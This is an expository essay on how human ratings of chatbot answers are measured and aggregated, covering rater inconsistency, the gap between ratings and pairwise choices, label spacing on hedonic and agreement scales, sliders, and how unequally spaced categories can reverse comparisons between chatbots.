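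Raters also sometimes reversed an order that looks obvious. On the four pairs of prompts that differ in substance, 7.9 per cent of the paired ratings put the milder prompt at least 15 points above the worse one. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Developers might reply that unstable ratings are noise, which disappears in a large enough average. Suppose a share q of the raters have no view of an answer and give it ratings that average m, while the other raters' ratings average v. The overall average is then (1 − q)·v + q·m. If q and m are the same for every answer, the gaps between answers are all multiplied by 1 − q, so they shrink but keep their proportions.

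The reply fails if q varies from answer to answer. Suppose m is 50, and all the raters have a view of answer A and rate it 80 on average. Only half have a view of answer B, and they rate it 90 on average. The overall averages are 80 for A and 70 for B, so B comes out lower even though its average among raters with a view is higher.

The PluriHarms data give some evidence that stability depends on the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme by dividing the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of her scores drawn at random from all themes. A ratio well below 1 means that she gives similar scores to the prompts in that theme. The ratios varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008). Age, education,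 politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

The researchers then divided the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and across all raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers describe the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but it is the difference between the two halves, and dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

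The 18.6 per cent figure is the paper's most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. The verdicts come from simulations in which five raters at a time voted on each prompt, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. In the paper's more detailed account, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. So some of the effect seems to come from using only half the raters, regardless of which half.

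A rater can also have a high inconsistency ratio without changing her mind. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how much harm they would do, and a careful rater who distinguishes them raises her ratio. Dropping the lenient raters corrects an error if they were careless, but if they were separating dangerous prompts from harmless ones on the same theme, it removes a reasonable opinion from the data and makes the remaining verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

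Repeating items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. Estimating one annotator's consistency takes about 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest an "unsure" option for annotators who have no view. Neither method would reveal that two annotators understand "helpful" differently.

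### Choosing one answer and rating another higher

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher number. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described such reversals in 1971, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite them as evidence that people construct their preferences. Reversals are a more serious problem for measurement than unequal steps. A reporting function that increases with liking gives a higher number to whatever the rater likes more, even if its steps are unequal, so no single u can produce both the choice and the ratings. Either the person's liking changed between the two tasks, or at least one task measures something other than liking.

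Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for this kind of conflict in judgements of chatbot answers. They used 500 pairs of short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group of 13 annotators rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers combined the judgements of three annotators for each item and compared the order implied by the ratings with the choices:

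| | Choice: tie | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and choices disagreed for 59.4 per cent of the pairs, but in about three quarters of those cases one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are to be expected on a seven-point scale when, as here, about 80 per cent of the answers score above 4. The two methods produced opposite winners for 14.2 per cent of all pairs.

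Different people did the rating and the choosing, so even these are not reversals in the original sense. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agreed when they all did the same task. They compared one annotator's choice with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored by the same rule, the ratings and choices in the table above agree 63.1 per cent of the time. The comparison is not exact, because a verdict from three people should be steadier than one person's choice, so two such verdicts should agree more often than one person and a majority. But it suggests that much of the 59 per cent reflects ordinary disagreement between annotators.

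Two further results suggest that the method of collecting judgements also matters. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, do both tasks for 42,000 comparisons. Its ratings and choices disagreed for 58 per cent of the pairs and gave opposite winners for about 9 per cent, which differences between people cannot explain. When people rated two answers side by side, the resulting order disagreed with the order from the separate ratings for 58 per cent of the pairs, although both tasks used the same seven-point scale. People may look for different things when they can see a rival answer.

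One pair of answers shows how this could work. Annotators who chose between them found the first dull and preferred the second because it was dense with content. Those who rated the answers separately marked the second down for being dense and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract says annotators did the opposite, rewarding density in ratings and accuracy in choices, so the study does not establish a general rule about which qualities annotators favour under each method.

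Bansal and colleagues also found that the comparison between trained systems depended on whether people rated answers or chose between them. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people chose between these answers and a reference chatbot's, the system based on choices won 11.2 percentage points more often than the untrained one, and the system based on ratings won 5.3 points more often. When people rated the answers instead, the large advantage of training on choices disappeared, with gains of 4.3 points for the system based on choices and 5.0 for the one based on ratings.

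All of this concerns one weak model's answers from 2023. The pairs on which ratings and choices conflicted were closer in quality than the others, so the rate of conflict should depend on how similar the answers are. The repeated ratings in PRISM show that one person can give very different grades to the same answer, which the earlier study could not show about people. They do not measure how often a person's ratings conflict with that person's choices.

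### Ratings that predict what people do

Non-attitudes do not predict behaviour, so we can test whether ratings reflect anything by looking at what people do afterwards. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether those people had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the following year.

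Less satisfied people were more likely to do these things in all three countries. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports, for example, that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent probability of quitting. People also became more likely to leave when their satisfaction fell below their own average, which rules out the possibility that some people simply give low numbers and also move around a lot.

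Kaiser and Oswald then compared the single rating with a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The rating predicted behaviour better in 9 of 12 cases, though often by a small margin. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the set of facts 8.9 per cent. Both figures include the variation explained by the person's age, the survey year and the person's own average. The gap was larger for job changes in the United Kingdom, where the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent.

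The relation was also close to a straight line. Each extra point of satisfaction lowered the probability of leaving by a fairly similar amount, though somewhat more at the bottom of the scale. Fitting a curve instead of a line improved the predictions very little. Kaiser and Oswald infer that people seem to have a reliable numerical scale for their feelings and can communicate it, although how they do this is unknown.

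In *Discourse on measurement* (2025), Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues called this conclusion unwarranted. They point out that the number of Beach Boys records a person has bought would predict arthritis and heart disease, because it correlates with age, but it does not measure health. A linear relationship doesn't show that two instruments measure the same thing either. The weight of a stack of identical blocks is a linear function of its height, yet a balance and a ruler measure different things.

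The comparison with a record collection is less damaging than it looks, because people with low job satisfaction leave their jobs and people with low housing satisfaction move house, so each rating predicts the action we would expect from its content. A sharper test would be whether job ratings predict resignations better than they predict house moves. The findings still make it very unlikely that satisfaction ratings are mostly non-attitudes, which is enough to answer Converse's objection.

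It is less clear how much of this carries over to chatbots. People have years to find out how they feel about a job or a marriage, but an annotator may read an answer to someone else's question once, for a minute, and never have to act on it. An equivalent test would check whether people who rate an answer highly go on to use it, or come back to the system that wrote it.

The straight line does not show that the steps are equal in liking either, because nobody knows how the probability of quitting depends on liking. Suppose three people like their jobs by amounts of 1, 4 and 9, and each reports the square root, giving ratings of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that the probability of quitting falls with the square root of liking, from 20 to 15 to 10 per cent. A plot of quitting against ratings is then straight, although the first step on the scale stands for 3 units of liking and the second for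 5.

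## How far apart the categories of a rating scale are

If people report the square root of their liking, each step on the scale covers more liking than the one below it. Other reporting functions would make the steps widest at the bottom, or at both ends. To find out what raters do, researchers need a model of how liking, which is continuous, turns into one of a few categories.

### Cut-points

On a form with five categories, a rater's reporting function consists of four cut-points, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < c₄, on the line of latent values. She gives the rating k when the latent value u lies between cₖ₋₁ and cₖ. Category 1 has no lower limit and category 5 has no upper limit.

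The function is linear, apart from rounding, if the cut-points are evenly spaced. Suppose they lie at 10, 20, 30 and 40. Categories 2, 3 and 4 then cover 10 units of liking each, while category 5 covers everything above 40. Answers with latent values of 45 and 85 both get a 5, even though they differ by four times the width of a middle category. On any form with a top and a bottom category, categories can be equally wide only between the outermost cut-points.

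The ends also distort averages. Suppose the rater's judgement of an answer varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Her average ratings would be:

| Latent value | Average rating | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.00 | |
| 35 | 3.93 | 0.93 |
| 45 | 4.62 | 0.69 |
| 55 | 4.93 | 0.31 |

Her cut-points are evenly spaced, and each answer is 10 units better than the one before. But the last improvement raises the average rating by only a third as much as the first.

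We cannot work out where the cut-points lie from ratings alone. If we stretch the upper half of the latent line, the upper cut-points move apart with it and the predicted ratings stay the same. To locate the cut-points, researchers have to add something to the ratings, such as a physical measurement, a judgement about the labels or an assumption about the shape of a distribution. The Greifswald psychologists estimated the cut-points between their verbal categories from graded comparisons, and some reward models learn cut-points in a similar way.

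### Nine phrases for liking food

Food researchers have studied the labels on their rating scales for longer than most other researchers have. Their standard scale is the 9-point hedonic scale, whose labels Peryam and colleagues wrote for the US Army. The labels run from "dislike extremely" through "dislike very much", "dislike moderately" and "dislike slightly" to "neither like nor dislike", and then through the matching phrases to "like extremely".

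In the early 1950s Jones, Peryam and Thurstone measured how much liking such phrases express. *The 9-point hedonic scale and hedonic ranking in food science* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2014) describes the procedure. More than 800 soldiers rated 51 words and phrases from −4, the greatest dislike, to +4, the greatest like. The researchers set the distances between these nine numbers by assuming that all the soldiers' ratings together followed a normal distribution, rather than by treating the numbers as evenly spaced. For example, about 2 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 14 per cent lies between one and two. If the soldiers had used +4 for 2 per cent of their ratings and +3 for 14 per cent, the cut-points on either side of +3 would be one standard deviation apart.

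Each phrase then had an average position and a spread. A small spread meant that the soldiers agreed on how much liking the phrase expressed. But the positions depend on the normal assumption, which is an assumption about the 51 phrases the researchers chose. A list with more lukewarm phrases would have produced a different distribution of ratings, and there is no reason why both distributions should be normal.

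Accounts differ on what the measurements were for. According to Wichchukit and O'Mahony, the developers used them to pick eleven unambiguous phrases, then cut these to nine because eleven did not fit across a typed page. Lim (2011) reports in *Hedonic scaling* that the developers had settled on the nine phrases in 1949, and that nobody used the later measurements to improve them. On either account, the developers did not choose the phrases for equal spacing, and Lim notes that the measurements showed unequal spacing.

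Peryam nevertheless suggested in 1952 that researchers number the phrases from 1 to 9 and calculate averages. Five years later he and a colleague wrote that the data were no better than ranks, but they defended averages on practical grounds. Most food researchers have since used averages.

Wichchukit and O'Mahony object that the numbers are only new names for the phrases. They point out that 9 minus 8 is 1, but "like extremely" minus "like very much" is hardly "dislike extremely", the phrase numbered 1. The same argument would wrongly rule out Celsius as an interval scale, since 21 degrees minus 20 degrees is a difference of 1 degree, not a temperature just above freezing. The measured spacing of the phrases is a better reason to doubt the averages.

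### Locating the labels by magnitude estimation

Schutz and Cardello (2001) tried to correct the spacing. They asked people to judge 44 phrases by magnitude estimation, a method that Stevens had promoted for brightness and loudness. A person gives the first phrase any number she chooses. If the next phrase expresses twice as much liking, she gives it a number twice as large.

People choose very different numbers, so Schutz and Cardello took the geometric mean of the numbers given to each phrase. Suppose one person gives two phrases 2 and 8, and another gives them 50 and 100. The geometric means are 10 and about 28, a ratio of about 2.8. If the second person had used 5 and 10, the means would be smaller but their ratio would be the same. An ordinary average would give the person with the larger numbers far more influence.

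Schutz and Cardello then placed the phrases along a line at the measured distances to make the labeled affective magnitude (LAM) scale. It keeps the nine phrases and adds "greatest imaginable like" and "greatest imaginable dislike" at the ends, and people may mark any point on the line. In their tests, it was as reliable as the 9-point scale and people found it as easy to use. It also separated well-liked foods somewhat better, possibly because the 9-point scale crowds them into its top categories.

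They also found that the ratios between LAM ratings were similar to the ratios between magnitude estimates of the same foods. This is weaker support than it seems, because researchers had used magnitude estimation to position the LAM labels. If magnitude estimation distorts measurements of liking, the LAM scale could have the same distortion.

The dispute about magnitude estimation is over what people do when asked for ratios. Suppose a person can sense only how far apart two likings are, and four phrases sit at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on her scale of liking. Asked for ratios, she may double her number at each step and answer 2, 4, 8 and 16. A researcher who takes these numbers at face value will conclude that the steps grow, although in her mind they are equal. Lim describes experiments in which people interpreted the same perceived relation as a "difference" or a "ratio", depending on the instructions.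 Lim takes the evidence to show that people can follow either instruction, with some error. We still don't know which set of numbers to add up, which is the same choice between φ and e^φ that the axioms for comparing gaps left open.

The extreme end labels can also compress the ratings. Very few foods come near the greatest imaginable pleasure, so most ratings may bunch in the middle of the line. *A listener preference model for spatial sound reproduction, incorporating affective response* describes a music study that used a related scale, also with unevenly spaced labels, and removed the two most extreme labels to avoid this compression.

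### Checking ratings against a ruler

Researchers can directly measure some of the things that people rate. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function from Objective Reality to Subjective Feelings*, asked people to rate how tall they were and compared the ratings with their actual heights. The relation was close to a straight line. People can therefore report a quantity in roughly equal steps, at least when it is as familiar as their own height. It is less certain that they do the same with liking, since they don't learn to measure it in standard units.

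Ratings depend on what else the rater has seen. In an experiment that Lim reviews, the psychologist Allen Parducci and a colleague had three groups rate the sizes of squares, which can also be measured with a ruler, on a 6-point scale. Each group saw a different range of sizes, but all three spread their ratings over most or all of the scale, so the same increase in size earned more points when the range was narrow. The raters had stretched or squeezed the whole set of cut-points to fit the squares they were shown.

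Parducci's range-frequency theory explains such ratings as a compromise between two tendencies. Under the range principle, raters divide the distance between the worst and the best item into equal parts, one for each category. Under the frequency principle, they try to use every category equally often. Suppose a rater sees one of two batches of ten chatbot answers, with these latent values:

- Mostly weak: 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, **25**, 40, 50
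- Mostly strong: 0, 10, **25**, 32, 35, 38, 41, 44, 47, 50

Both batches run from 0 to 50, so under the range principle each of the five categories covers 10 units and the answer at 25 gets a 3 in either batch. Under the frequency principle, each category contains two answers, so the answer at 25 gets a 4 in the weak batch, where it is the third best, and a 2 in the strong one. A rater who compromises between the two principles will grade it between 3 and 4 in the weak batch and between 2 and 3 in the strong one.

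The frequency principle also makes the steps unequal. To separate the many weak answers in the first batch, the rater must put her cut-points close together at the lower end. If she places each one halfway between neighbouring answers, they fall at 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 and 32.5, so category 3 covers 6 units of liking and category 4 covers 16. Changing the mix of answers changes these widths, even if the raters, the form and the instructions stay the same.

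Lim reports that the tendency to use categories equally often is weaker when the form has more categories and stronger when people rate more items. This tendency should also have affected the height ratings in Oswald's study if people compared themselves with everyone they know. Because most heights lie near the average, the cut-points would crowd together in the middle and the line would bend into an S. The line was nearly straight, which suggests that the effect was small for height.

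Context may change how much people like something as well as how they report it. In a study of soft drinks with different amounts of sugar, people rated the same drink as sweeter when most of the other drinks contained little sugar. The amount of sugar they found most pleasant also fell. Moving the cut-points can't explain the second result, because the drink a person likes most gets the highest rating under any increasing reporting function. Lim also describes experiments in which people compared two pairs of tones and said which pair differed more in loudness. Their answers depended on the range of tones in the experiment, even though they never gave a number.

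How raters group items affects how much a good item lowers the ratings of the others. When researchers served weak fruit juices alongside full-strength ones, people liked the weak juices less if told that all the drinks were fruit juices than if told that the weak ones were "commercial drinks". If annotators think of a chatbot's poems and its tax advice as separate kinds of answer, a brilliant poem may do less to lower the rating of the next piece of tax advice.

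### Avoiding the ends

People often avoid the top and bottom categories in case something better or worse comes later. Lim notes that a 9-point scale can in effect become a 7-point one. A rater who saves the 9 sets the cut-point between 8 and 9 very high, so her 8 covers a wide range of liking. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe the same reluctance as a feeling that 8 is farther from 9 than 4 is from 5.

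Ho (2019), in *A new approach to measuring Overall Liking with the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, estimated the spacing from ratings of ham. Ninety people each tasted four of ten hams and rated 15 aspects of them, including overall liking, on the 9-point scale. In the simplest version of Ho's model, the probabilities of adjacent categories satisfy

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = β − θ − τₖ,

where β is how likeable the ham is, θ is how critical the taster is, and τₖ is the threshold at which the tasters are equally likely to choose category k and the one below it. Distances on this scale are in logits, the units of log-odds. Ho found that the distance between neighbouring categories grew steadily away from the neutral centre.

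This fits the idea that people avoid the ends, but some of the widening comes from the way Ho drew the boundaries. Each boundary is the point where the average rating is halfway between two categories, and an average rises slowly near the end of any bounded scale. Even if the thresholds were evenly spaced at 0.45 logits, the smallest spacing Ho's guidelines recommend for nine categories, the points where the average rating reaches 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 would be about 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1 logits apart. So the widening alone doesn't show that tasters use uneven thresholds.

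Ho's thresholds were uneven, however. The thresholds around "neither like nor dislike" and "like slightly" came out in the wrong order, which can happen when few people choose a category. Ho had to merge categories to fix this, which left only four of the nine for the single question about overall liking. Converting the ratings to logits made little practical difference in this study. Neither the raw nor the converted scores showed a significant difference between the hams in the main analysis, so the data were a poor test of whether uneven steps would have changed the ranking.

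### Words and numbers

Many scales that are called 9-point hedonic scales have the numbers from 1 to 9 with a label only at each end, instead of a phrase for every point. Wichchukit and O'Mahony argue that people use the numbered and worded forms differently. On the numbered form, people compare the foods with each other and choose numbers that show how far apart they are in liking, so a food just behind the favourite might get an 8 and one far behind a 1. Another person may show the same pattern with lower numbers. On the worded form, people seem to compare each food with the phrases, and the other foods matter less.

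When people can go back, taste again and change their numbers, they make fewer mistakes, such as giving a higher number to a food they like less. This supports the account that they have to remember the other foods to use the form. Wichchukit and O'Mahony conclude that numbered ratings are better than ordinal data because the numbers give some information about spacing, but not as good as interval data because neighbouring categories still feel further apart near the ends of the scale.

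Numbers had a stronger advantage over words in an experiment with electric shocks, reported in *Category scales*. People felt shocks that ranged from barely noticeable to the most they would tolerate, and judged how far each one was from a given word or number. The researchers used conjoint measurement to work out separate scales for the shocks and the labels. The numbers from 1 to 7 were roughly evenly spaced for every person, unlike the words. Six words that appeared in two lists had roughly the same spacing in both.

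Developers who write a rating form therefore have to choose between words, which give raters a steadier point of reference but are unevenly spaced in meaning, and numbers, which seem evenly spaced but which people fit to whatever items they are comparing. The shock experiment measured what people took the numbers to mean, but they may use the numbers differently when most answers in a batch are good or when they are saving the top number for a better answer.

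### Sliders

A slider from 0 to 100 has so many positions that rounding hardly matters, but it still has two ends and does not constrain the shape of the reporting function. A person can report the square root of her liking on a slider just as well as on a five-category scale.

Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, randomly assigned students to a slider or a 7-point scale. Both ran from "not at all" to "extremely". For two weeks, the students used their phones to rate 14 moods and sensations, such as happiness, stress and loneliness, up to six times a day. The analysis covered 56 students who used the slider and 63 who used the 7-point scale.

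The slider produced moderately higher averages and fewer answers of exactly zero. One likely reason is that someone who feels very slightly lonely can put the slider at 4, while on a seven-category scale the nearest choice is "not at all". The slider averages also correlated much more strongly with mental health questionnaires the students had filled in beforehand. Haslbeck and colleagues recommend sliders for feelings that vary close to one end of the scale. The same advice would apply to rating the quality of a good chatbot's answers, most of which lie near the top.

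Earlier comparisons of category scales and sliders disagreed. Haslbeck and colleagues cite two in which people stayed nearer the middle with five categories than with a slider, a third in which they reached the top of the scale less often with a slider, and several that found no difference in averages. None of these results shows that slider positions are evenly spaced. A finer scale can correlate better with a questionnaire because it loses less information, even if its positions are unevenly spaced. Some of the Greifswald students had used sliders for their direct ratings, and most ratings in those studies departed from a straight line.

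A much larger study, *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Cloos, Siepe and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people can use a slider as they intend. It followed 3,761 Norwegian adults who rated their feelings on their phones for 30 days. When asked afterwards to set a slider to exactly 31 in one attempt, 87 per cent landed between 30 and 32. When asked which position meant "neutral" on a scale of happiness from 0 to 100, 82 per cent chose a point within 5 of the middle. Their ratings of imagined events, such as losing a wallet, changed little from before the month to after it, with median changes between 0 and 5 points.

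Inaccurate thumb movements are therefore not the problem, and most people put neutral at the middle of the scale. The minority who put it elsewhere tended to put it near their own average for the month, with a correlation of more than 0.7. Some people apparently treat their usual mood as neutral, so a 60 from them may mean "the same as always". Even two people who agree on what 0, 50 and 100 mean can differ everywhere in between.

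### How unequal the steps are

For forms that ask people whether they agree with a statement, *Quantifying the qualities of language* gives measured positions for the usual labels, with neutral at 0. On the common five-category version the gaps are:

| Label | Average position | Gap from the label above |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −71.3 | |
| Disagree | −50.6 | 20.7 |
| Neutral | 0 | 50.6 |
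| Agree | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Strongly agree | 90.0 | 25.6 |

The largest gap between neighbouring labels is about three times the smallest, and the wide gaps are in the middle. This does not necessarily contradict the food results, where the categories widened towards the ends, because the gap between two labels is not the width of a category. If people choose the label nearest their view, the cut-points fall halfway between labels, at −61, −25, 32 and 77. The three inner categories then cover about 36, 58 and 45 units, so the widest is only 1.6 times the narrowest. People who also avoid the ends of the scale will use "agree" and "disagree" for a wider range of views, which could make the categories more equal.

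Other lists of words are also unevenly spaced. A U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics table puts "very" at 77, "very much" at 83, "extremely" at 95 and "completely" at 100, so a form that used these four terms as consecutive steps would have gaps of 6, 12 and 5. A designer could pick more evenly spaced words. The psychologist Bernard Bass and co-authors measured 39 expressions of frequency and 44 of amount, and suggested sets of labels for forms with four to nine points. Their results held across three groups differing in age and occupation.

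Such corrections work only for the average person. The standard deviation for "disagree" was 49, more than twice the gap between "disagree" and "strongly disagree", so individuals placed the same word in very different positions. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with measured positions would still leave most raters with the wrong spacing.

The evidence for unequal spacing is strongest for worded scales of food liking and agreement, where researchers have found it repeatedly or found large differences. One gap between neighbouring labels can be two or three times as wide as another, though the categories people actually use may be more even. The shock experiment found roughly equal spacing for plain numbers from 1 to 7, but the mix of items and raters' tendency to avoid the ends of the scale can disturb it. None of these studies measured the labels on chatbot forms, such as "acceptable" or "correct,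 clear and notably helpful". Those labels describe several qualities at once, so their spacing could also depend on whether an answer fell short in accuracy or in clarity.

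## Why adding unequally spaced ratings can reverse a comparison

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer the same three prompts, and one rater grades every answer from 1 to 5. She gives A's answers 3, 3 and 3, and B's answers 1, 4 and 5. B's ratings add up to 10 and A's to 9, so B wins.

Now suppose she finds an answer she grades 1 much worse than one she grades 2, but sees little difference between a 4 and a 5. If the five categories are worth 0, 4, 7, 8 and 9 units of her liking, A's answers are worth 7 each, or 21 in total, while B's are worth 0 + 8 + 9 = 17. A now has the higher total, although neither her ratings nor the order of the categories has changed.

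The comparison can reverse because the gaps between categories are unequal. An answer's value is the value of category 1 plus all the gaps between category 1 and the answer's own category, so a total includes each gap once for every answer rated above it.

| Gap | A's answers above it | B's answers above it | B minus A | Size if steps are equal | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, from 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
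| g₂, from 2 to 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| g₃, from 3 to 4 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| g₄, from 4 to 5 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

B's lead is therefore 2g₃ + g₄ − g₁ − g₂, which is 1 with equal steps and −4 in the example. Less uneven spacing can also remove the lead. If the gaps are 8, 8, 5 and 6, the two chatbots tie at 48 each (counting category 1 as 0), although the largest gap is only 1.6 times the smallest. Some measured labels for food and agreement are spaced more unevenly than that.

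### When no respacing can change the order

If one chatbot has at least as many answers above every gap as the other, no gap counts against it, so it cannot lose under any spacing. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. When both chatbots have the same number of ratings, we can test for it by sorting each list from lowest to highest and checking that every rating in one list is at least as high as the rating in the same position in the other.

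For example, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 dominate ratings of 2, 4 and 4. Their total is higher both with equal steps (12 to 10) and with the unequal values above (24 to 20). It would be higher with any other increasing values too, because a 3 is always worth more than a 2, a 5 is worth more than a 4, and the remaining 4s cancel out.

If neither chatbot dominates the other, some spacing of the ratings will reverse their order. A has more answers than B above g₁, so if g₁ is 100 and the other gaps are 1, A wins. B has more answers than A above g₃, so if g₃ is 100 and the others are 1, B wins. When each chatbot is ahead at some gap, we can't tell from the ratings alone which is better. This typically happens when one chatbot is steady and the other is sometimes brilliant and sometimes terrible.

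Knowing a little about the spacing can still settle some of these comparisons. Suppose a third chatbot gets 2, 5 and 5. It doesn't dominate A, because its lowest rating is below 3. Its lead over A is 2g₃ + 2g₄ − g₂, so A can win only if the step from 2 to 3 is more than twice the distance from 3 to 5, which would make it more than four times as large as the smaller of the two steps above it. A researcher who is confident that no step is three times as large as any other can therefore trust the total, even without an interval scale.

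She could also compare medians, which do not depend on spacing. A's median rating is 3 and B's is 4, and a 4 is better than a 3 however far apart they are. But the median does not reflect how bad B's worst answer was, which may be what she most needs to know.

### Totals of different lengths

The two conversations in the first section, one with two ratings and one with four, changed places when the form's numbering started from a different number. If A has n ratings and B has m, adding b to every rating changes A's lead by (n − m)·b. When n and m are equal, the shift has no effect. When they differ, some value of b will reverse the order, even if one chatbot's ratings are all higher than the other's. Fifty answers rated 5 total 250, and sixty answers rated 1 total 60. On a form numbered from 21 to 25, the totals are 1,250 and 1,260, so the chatbot with the sixty lowest possible ratings wins.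 An interval scale allows this renumbering because its zero is arbitrary.

A meaningful zero removes the problem of comparing lists of different lengths. Suppose A answers one more prompt and gets another 3, and the rater considers an answer rated 3 no better or worse than no answer, so a 3 is worth 0. We can then add 3s to the shorter list until the lists are equally long, and compare the sorted lists as before. B's ratings become 1, 3, 4 and 5, against A's four 3s. The extra prompt doesn't change B's lead, which is still 2g₃ + g₄ − g₁ − g₂, so the comparison still depends on the spacing between ratings.

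### Averages when each category covers a range

The calculations so far assume that every 4 is worth the same, but under the cut-point model of the previous section, a 4 covers a range of liking. If the cut-points are 10, 20, 30 and 40, one chatbot's ratings of 3, 4 and 5 might come from answers worth 21, 31 and 41, which add up to 93. Another chatbot's ratings of 2, 4 and 4 might come from answers worth 19, 39 and 39, which add up to 97. The rater then likes the first chatbot less overall, even though its ratings dominate the second's.

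It would take bad luck for one chatbot's answers all to lie at the bottom of their categories while the other's lie at the top. A systematic error is more likely when one chatbot's quality varies more than the other's. Suppose the rater's liking for each chatbot's answers follows a normal distribution, and she grades a very large number of them using the same evenly spaced cut-points:

| Chatbot | Mean liking | Standard deviation | Average rating |
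|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 35 | 5 | 4.00 |
| Erratic, equally good | 35 | 20 | 3.67 |
| Erratic, better | 38 | 20 | 3.85 |
| Erratic, better still | 40 | 20 | 3.97 |

The ratings undervalue the erratic chatbots because even their best answers get only a 5. The first seems worse than the steady chatbot, although the rater likes both equally on average. The second also seems worse, although she likes it more, and the third seems about the same, although it is 5 units better. Collecting more ratings would only make a researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

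Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated all three errors: finding a difference that isn't there, missing one that is, and getting the order backwards. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the ordered response scales common in questionnaires. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the category numbers as measured amounts. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to methods for such data, puts the number of these articles at 68.

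Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several questions neither solves nor lessens the problem, though researchers often hope it will cancel out the errors. Averaging reduces random error, but if every question compresses the top of the scale, the average will too. They also warn that there is no sure way to detect the problem while treating the ratings as amounts.

They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the cut-points together with a normal distribution of liking behind the ratings. Such a model could recover the order of the means in the table above if it allowed the chatbots to have different standard deviations. It assumes a shape for the distribution instead of equal steps between ratings.

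### Bond and Lang on average happiness

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) argued that this second assumption cannot be justified either. They examined surveys in which people say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of happiness, and Bond and Lang asked when such data can show that one group is happier on average than another.

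The table below combines an example from the 2014 version of the paper (the first pair of groups) with one from a 2016 draft (the second pair). The last two columns come from fitting a normal distribution to each group, with the cut-points between the three categories fixed at 0 and 1.

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
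| P | 55% | 25% | 20% | −0.18 | 1.40 |
| Q | 55% | 30% | 15% | −0.14 | 1.10 |
| R | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| S | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

P dominates Q, because the two groups have equally many people in the lowest category and P has more in the highest. Yet P has the lower estimated mean. In both groups 55 per cent of people are below 0, so the centre of each curve is about an eighth of its own standard deviation below 0. P's curve must be wider than Q's to have more people above 1, so its centre is further below 0.

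S dominates R and also has the higher estimated mean, so S seems clearly happier. But S also has the larger standard deviation, and Bond and Lang use this to reverse the order. If X is a person's happiness on the normal scale, then −e^(−cX), with c above 0, puts everyone in the same order and fits the survey answers equally well. It stretches the lower part of the scale. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ on the normal scale has a new mean of

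−exp(−cμ + ½c²σ²),

which falls as σ rises. R overtakes S when c exceeds about 1.75. At c = 2, R's mean is −0.75 and S's is −0.77, and each unit down the original scale is worth about 7.4 times as much as the unit above it.

The opposite transformation, e^(cX), stretches the upper part of the scale, so a larger standard deviation raises the transformed mean. Both transformations produce lognormal distributions, skewed to the left in the first case and to the right in the second. If two groups have different means and different standard deviations, one of these transformations will reverse the order of the means for a large enough c. Neither can reverse the order if the standard deviations are exactly equal, but estimates from large samples almost never are.

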